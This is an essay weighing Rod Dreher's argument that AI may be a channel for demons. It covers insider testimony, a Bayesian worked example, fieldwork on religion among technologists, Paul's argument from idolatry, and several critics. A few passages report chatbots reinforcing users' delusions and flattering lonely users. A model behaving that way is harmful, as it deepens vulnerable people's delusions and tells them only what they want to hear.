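Dreher's argument from insider testimony assumes that people who build or fund AI know better than outsiders what it is. This is true in many respects. An engineer can explain how a company trained a chatbot, what it does in tests and how often it fails, but that work doesn't teach anyone to recognize a spirit. If an engineer and an exorcist disagreed about whether a demon was using a chatbot, Dreher would presumably believe the exorcist.

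Engineers may compare AI to spirits because they don't expect to understand it. In *The future of the religious past* (The Immanent Frame, 2026), the sociologist Stef Aupers recalls a software designer who told him in 2001 that artificial intelligences "will be our spirits". The designer predicted that these machines would become "too complex for us to understand", so people would have to talk to them and strike bargains with them.

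Anyone who treats insiders' words as evidence should also consider the insiders who disagree. Avital Balwit is chief of staff to Dario Amodei at Anthropic and has friends across the AI labs. In *Searching for God in Silicon Valley* (2026), she calls "building God" a running joke at Bay Area parties and says that no one she has met means it literally. It would be hard to dismiss her as a blinkered materialist, since she prays, goes to churches and synagogues, and thinks that religion might be true.

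Balwit can speak only for the people she has met, and her employer has an interest in making its work sound less alarming. Her denial is also narrow. She says only that AI's builders don't think they are making something supernatural, so a demon might still use the machine without their knowledge. But in that case, they can't be reporting the demon when they use religious language.

Casey Shutt, a pastor in Oklahoma City who defends Kingsnorth's essay in Mere Orthodoxy, relies more on the builders' unease than on their opinions. He cites the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's fear that the machines "might take over", Sam Altman's admission that he has felt "vertigo", and a journalist's finding that people who work with AI often have nightmares about it. He points out that makers of electric cars don't suffer from "EV vertigo". That is fair, but people don't expect electric cars to take over the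 world, and a dangerous machine would frighten its makers whether or not a spirit was using it. Shutt concedes that this evidence doesn't show dark powers at work "on its own", but he thinks it does when combined with the Bible.

### A worked example

Dreher could accept all this and still say that the quotations are some evidence for his conclusion. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more likely technologists would be to talk this way if demons were involved in AI than if they were not. The numbers in this example are made up to show the arithmetic.

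Suppose a reader starts by giving demonic involvement a 1% chance. Suppose also that the chance of hearing prominent technologists talk about gods and demons is 90% if demons are involved and 60% if they aren't. The quotations are then 1.5 times as likely if the demons are real. In 10,000 imaginary worlds, 100 have demons in their AI, and 90 of those also have the quotations. Of the 9,900 worlds without demons, 5,940 have the quotations. So a reader who has heard them is in one of 6,030 worlds, and only 90 of those have the demons:

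$$\frac{90}{90 + 5{,}940} \approx 1.5\%$$

The quotations raise the probability from 1% to about 1.5%. To raise it to 50%, they would need to be 99 times as likely with demons as without them. A reader who already gave demons a 30% chance would rise to about 39%, but most of that confidence would come from the reader's earlier belief.

More quotations would strengthen Dreher's case if they were independent. Ten independent remarks, each 1.5 times as likely if demons are involved, would raise the first reader's probability that demons are involved from 1% to about 37%. But technologists borrow from one another. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion at Knox College, says on Hunger for Wholeness' *Apocalyptic AI and the Stories Technology Tells with Robert Geraci* that Ray Kurzweil "kind of riffed off" the work of the roboticist Hans Moravec. Ten people repeating the party joke that Balwit describes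 would be little more evidence than one person telling it.

The ratio in the example is low because we have good reason to expect religious language even if no demon is involved. Geraci thinks Moravec and others used it on purpose, although they had more or less rejected traditional religion. They lived in a country where Christian ideas were widespread, and they wrote about immortality and the end of the world. Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, argues that computing culture reuses religious patterns because people developed those patterns to cope with anxiety about life, death and the future. An atheist with the same anxieties could easily use the same words.

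The ratio may not be above 1. The First Things essay on ChatGPT points out that the Church Fathers expected demons to work subtly, mostly through people's attention and hidden vices. Such demons might prefer engineers who found the idea ridiculous. Dreher could reply that demons also want worship, which is harder to get in secret. But he would then need to say which behaviour he expects from them before he looks at what technologists say.

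### Are Musk and Levandowski typical?

People remember Musk's demon and Levandowski's church because they are unusual. An engineer who calls a chatbot a large statistical model doesn't make headlines, so a collection of famous quotations will make the industry look more religious than it is. Researchers who have studied religion in Silicon Valley give a more accurate picture, though none has measured how common it is there.

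Aupers did the most systematic fieldwork of the three scholars considered here. He spent four months in Silicon Valley in 2001 and held about 40 in-depth interviews with people in computing, nanotechnology, virtual reality and AI. He found two attitudes. Some people expected technology to save them, including a programmer calling himself "Reason" who said, "I will become a god!" Others found their own software so opaque and unpredictable that it felt to them as if it had "a spirit of its own". Aupers calls this animism, the belief that material things have spirits, and thinks it comes from dealing with powerful things that people can't understand or control.

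Aupers doesn't say how many of the 40 held either view, and the interviews are about 25 years old. In his Immanent Frame essay, he argues that AI has made his analysis more relevant, but admits that the evidence for AI animism is "overly anecdotal". The programmers' sense that software was alive is weak evidence of spirits, because he heard it from people working on ordinary programs long before ChatGPT.

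Geraci worked mainly from books. While planning a dissertation on religion, science and art, he picked robots because he thought they were cool, and found that roboticists were writing about immortality and the resurrection of the dead. Their books are good evidence that the religious themes were there, but weaker evidence of what the many engineers who never wrote a book about the future thought. Geraci later spent a summer at Carnegie Mellon University and asked to meet Moravec, who replied that he was "really too busy making it happen" to talk.

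Epstein combines interviews with well-known examples, such as Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment about a future superintelligence that tortures everyone who heard about it and didn't help to build it. Eliezer Yudkowsky banned discussion of it on his forum LessWrong, saying that it had psychologically damaged some readers. The Basilisk is closer to Dreher's demon than Levandowski's kindly god is, because people feared it and it would do terrible things. But like Levandowski's god, it is a machine that no one has built yet.

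Epstein raises the objection that many such people have their "tongues in cheeks". In reply, he cites Lincoln Cannon, a Mormon transhumanist and the head of a start-up, who says of the resurrection of the dead and the coming technological "singularity" that "in my mind they're the same thing". Cannon's example shows that technologists don't always speak figuratively. He is also a religious believer who has fitted technology into his faith, and he welcomes the result.

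Recent reports suggest that this way of talking has spread. In another version of his column *Has Silicon Valley Finally Found its God?* (2025), James Emery White quotes Geraci as saying, "What was once very weird is kind of everywhere." Shullenberger (2026), in *Silicon Valley has embraced a strange new faith*, writes that the AI era often seems "more consumed by theological concerns than by technical ones".

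The speakers often present their religious language as a comparison. The newsletter Creative Good quotes a founder of A.G.I. House, a mansion used for AI gatherings, who called AI "something analogous to the Second Coming". In White's column, Mark Zuckerberg says of colleagues who talk about building one true AI that "it's almost as if they think they're creating God". Meanwhile, Religion Watch's *Outspoken faith finds a niche in Silicon Valley* (2026) relays a San Francisco Standard report that rank-and-file workers in the industry are embracing Christianity, partly to answer questions that AI has raised.

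This research makes it more believable that a fair number of technologists have religious or nearly religious attitudes to AI. If that is all Dreher wants to say, the evidence supports him well. But the research also makes the quotations weaker evidence for demons, because it gives ordinary explanations for why technologists talk this way. Liberal Currents' *Elon Musk's Artificial God* uses much the same material to argue that tech leaders have built themselves a "strange substitute for religion".

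### The argument from idolatry

Dreher could make a better argument that doesn't need engineers to know anything about spirits. In 1 Corinthians 10, Paul warns Christians against taking part in pagan sacrifices. He doesn't think an idol has any power of its own, but he says in verse 20 that pagans offer their sacrifices to demons and not to God. The pagans presumably thought they were honouring their own gods, but Paul's warning doesn't depend on what they thought.

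A Christian could say the same about AI. The machine may be as mindless as a statue, but if people worship it, demons are involved, whatever the worshippers intend. For someone who already accepts Paul's teaching, this is a serious argument. It relies on Levandowski only for what he wanted to worship, which he knows, though he is no authority on demons. His account of the Godhead as hardware and software also no longer counts against Dreher.

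Christian writers have also described how demons might exploit lifeless things. The First Things essay uses Augustine's account of diviners whose vices led them to see revelations in meaningless animal entrails, a mistake that demons noticed and encouraged. In *demonic possession and artificial intelligence*, culturedopinion explains that Thomas Aquinas went further and held that angels and demons could move matter or work directly on someone's imagination, which would let them act on a computer.

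Dreher comes close to the argument from idolatry in his known statements on AI but doesn't make it. In his reply to Worth's profile, he treats idolatry as what would remain if there were no literal demons in AI. By Paul's reasoning in 1 Corinthians 10:20, worshipping AI would itself involve demons. Dreher also told Oppenheimer that he had "made idols of family and place", and above all of his father, but he didn't mention demons. He doesn't cite the verse in any of these statements, though he writes so much that he may well have used it somewhere.

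Even in this form, the argument needs evidence that people worship AI. Levandowski planned to, but nobody has recorded a service at his original church, and a joke about building God isn't worship. The pastor Doug Wilson usefully distinguishes idols that Christians must destroy, such as a statue of Baal, from those they must put back in their proper place. He puts AI in the second group, along with money. Paul calls greed idolatry, yet Christians may still handle money after they repent.

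Wilson's comparison makes it harder to treat AI as a special case. If every kind of idolatry involves demons, AI is a portal to the demonic in the same sense that a bank account is. In *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV (2026) says that technology is not "inherently evil" but is "never neutral", because it takes on the characteristics of the people who "devise, finance, regulate, and use it". He warns about an old kind of idolatry. According to The Good Newsroom's *Pope Leo's AI Encyclical Warns of Temptation to Build Future Excluding God*, his phrase "Babel syndrome" refers to "the idolatry of profit".

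Shutt tries to show what is different about AI. He reads the Tower of Babel and Ephesians 6:12 as evidence that demonic powers stand behind human attempts to build a kingdom without God. He then notes that many worries about AI involve deception, from deepfakes to students passing off its work as their own, and sees in this the "fingerprints of the 'Father of Lies'". But students cheated before chatbots existed, and people have plenty of their own reasons to lie. Shutt also takes Isaiah 14, one of his main biblical passages, to be about Satan, though he admits that interpreters since the Reformation have tended to read it as the boast of a Babylonian king.

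Paul's verse is also too weak to support Dreher's conclusion. Paul says that idolaters have dealings with demons. Dreher goes further when he compares AI to a Ouija board or to the severed head in Lewis's novel, which suggests that demons speak through the idol. The claim about demons also rests entirely on Paul's authority. For readers who don't accept that authority, Levandowski's church shows only that a rich engineer wanted to worship a machine.

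### Critics and possible replies

The First Things essayist agrees with Dreher that people are treating chatbots as spiritual intermediaries, and thinks this is dangerous. But the essayist starts from the premise that ChatGPT has "no mind, no soul, no intention". It predicts what users expect, and the spirit they sense is "a reflection of our own appetites". Users hand over judgement to something that can't judge. All of this could happen without a demon, and the essayist's advice, to watch one's attention and treat AI as a tool, would be the same either way.

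Medical evidence supports part of this picture. RAND's *Are AI Companies Actually Ready to Play God?* (2025) describes an analysis of 43 cases of what some call AI psychosis, in which conversations with AI reinforced people's delusions. Some users believed they were in contact with "the universe or a higher power". The cases resemble those in the New York Times report that prompted Dreher's comparison with Lewis's head. They show that someone can sincerely report a presence in the machine because a chatbot has reinforced a delusion.

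Dreher can reply that a demon might work through this weakness. Seen & Unseen, a Christian magazine, notes that early Christian thinkers understood demons as makers of illusions and deceptive signs, and the First Things essayist says that demons "mirror us, flatter us", much as the algorithm does. The reply is consistent, but if a chatbot flatters lonely people in the same way with or without a demon behind it, nobody can use the flattery to tell which kind they are using.

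In the Church Times, Brown asks whether it even makes sense to wonder if there are really demons in the machines, and answers that in some contexts the question "could be very helpful". It could remind people who already believe in a world full of spirits that some spirits are malevolent deceivers. Brown thinks everyone needs some such reminder, because a chatbot that only tells people what they want to hear turns each of them into "a little Stalin". He is defending the question as useful, though, and a useful warning can be false. He also says that evolution has primed humans to look for purpose in whatever they deal with, which would explain why people sense a presence in the machines even if no spirit is there.

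Some of the sharpest criticism of Dreher's standards of evidence comes from Christians who share his belief in the supernatural. In Christianity Today's *Make Christianity Spooky Again* (2024), the theologian Brad East says he readily believes the miracle stories in *Living in Wonder*, at least as events that could have happened. But on aliens, the government and Silicon Valley, he finds Dreher "too confident in his assertions, too deferential to insiders". On aliens, he recommends following the apostle Thomas, who doubted first. East's criticism applies to the argument from insider testimony, and a reader can accept it and still believe in angels and demons.

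John Beckett, a Pagan, goes even further in accepting Dreher's stories. In Patheos' *Rod Dreher, Re-enchantment, and Bad Metaphysics*, he challenges none of the religious experiences in the book, only Dreher's interpretation of them. He doesn't see why a spirit outside Christianity has to be a demon. Dreher himself reports the anthropologist Tanya Luhrmann's finding that the same spiritual techniques work for Christians and Pagans, which Beckett takes as evidence for many gods. He worries that Dreher's view will lead to a new Satanic Panic, in which Christians demonize their neighbours. If Beckett is right, then even if Dreher proved that a spirit was speaking through a chatbot, he would still have to show that it was evil.

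Joseph Holmes, a Christian critic, says in Religion & Liberty Online's *Living in Wonder Enchants the Heart but Leaves the Mind Confused* that Dreher wants analytical thinking to give way to intuition some of the time but never explains when. One of his examples is the question "What's the evidence that AI is a demon?" Holmes notes that intuition leads astrologers and Pagans to conclusions Dreher rejects, and that Dreher doesn't describe a case where reasoning made him give up something he had felt was true.

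Dreher has a partial answer to that in his interview with Oppenheimer. Besides the witnesses he left out of the book, he recalls a highly educated friend who believed God told him what to do every day. Dreher came to think the friend was simply following his own desires. So he does reject some supernatural claims, even from sincere and intelligent people. But he says he finally "had to make a guess" about his witnesses, and he knew much more about them than he is likely to know about an engineer quoted in a magazine.

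Holmes finds better methods within Dreher's own tradition. The exorcists in *Living in Wonder* check for natural explanations before they conclude that someone is possessed. An exorcist who did the same with a chatbot would have to start with its training data and what the user had typed. Holmes also cites the Bible's instruction that the Israelites judge a prophet by whether his predictions came true. Dreher has not said how a chatbot would behave differently if a demon were using it. Shutt, who sides with Dreher, expects that nobody will find out whether demons are at work in AI until the end of the world.
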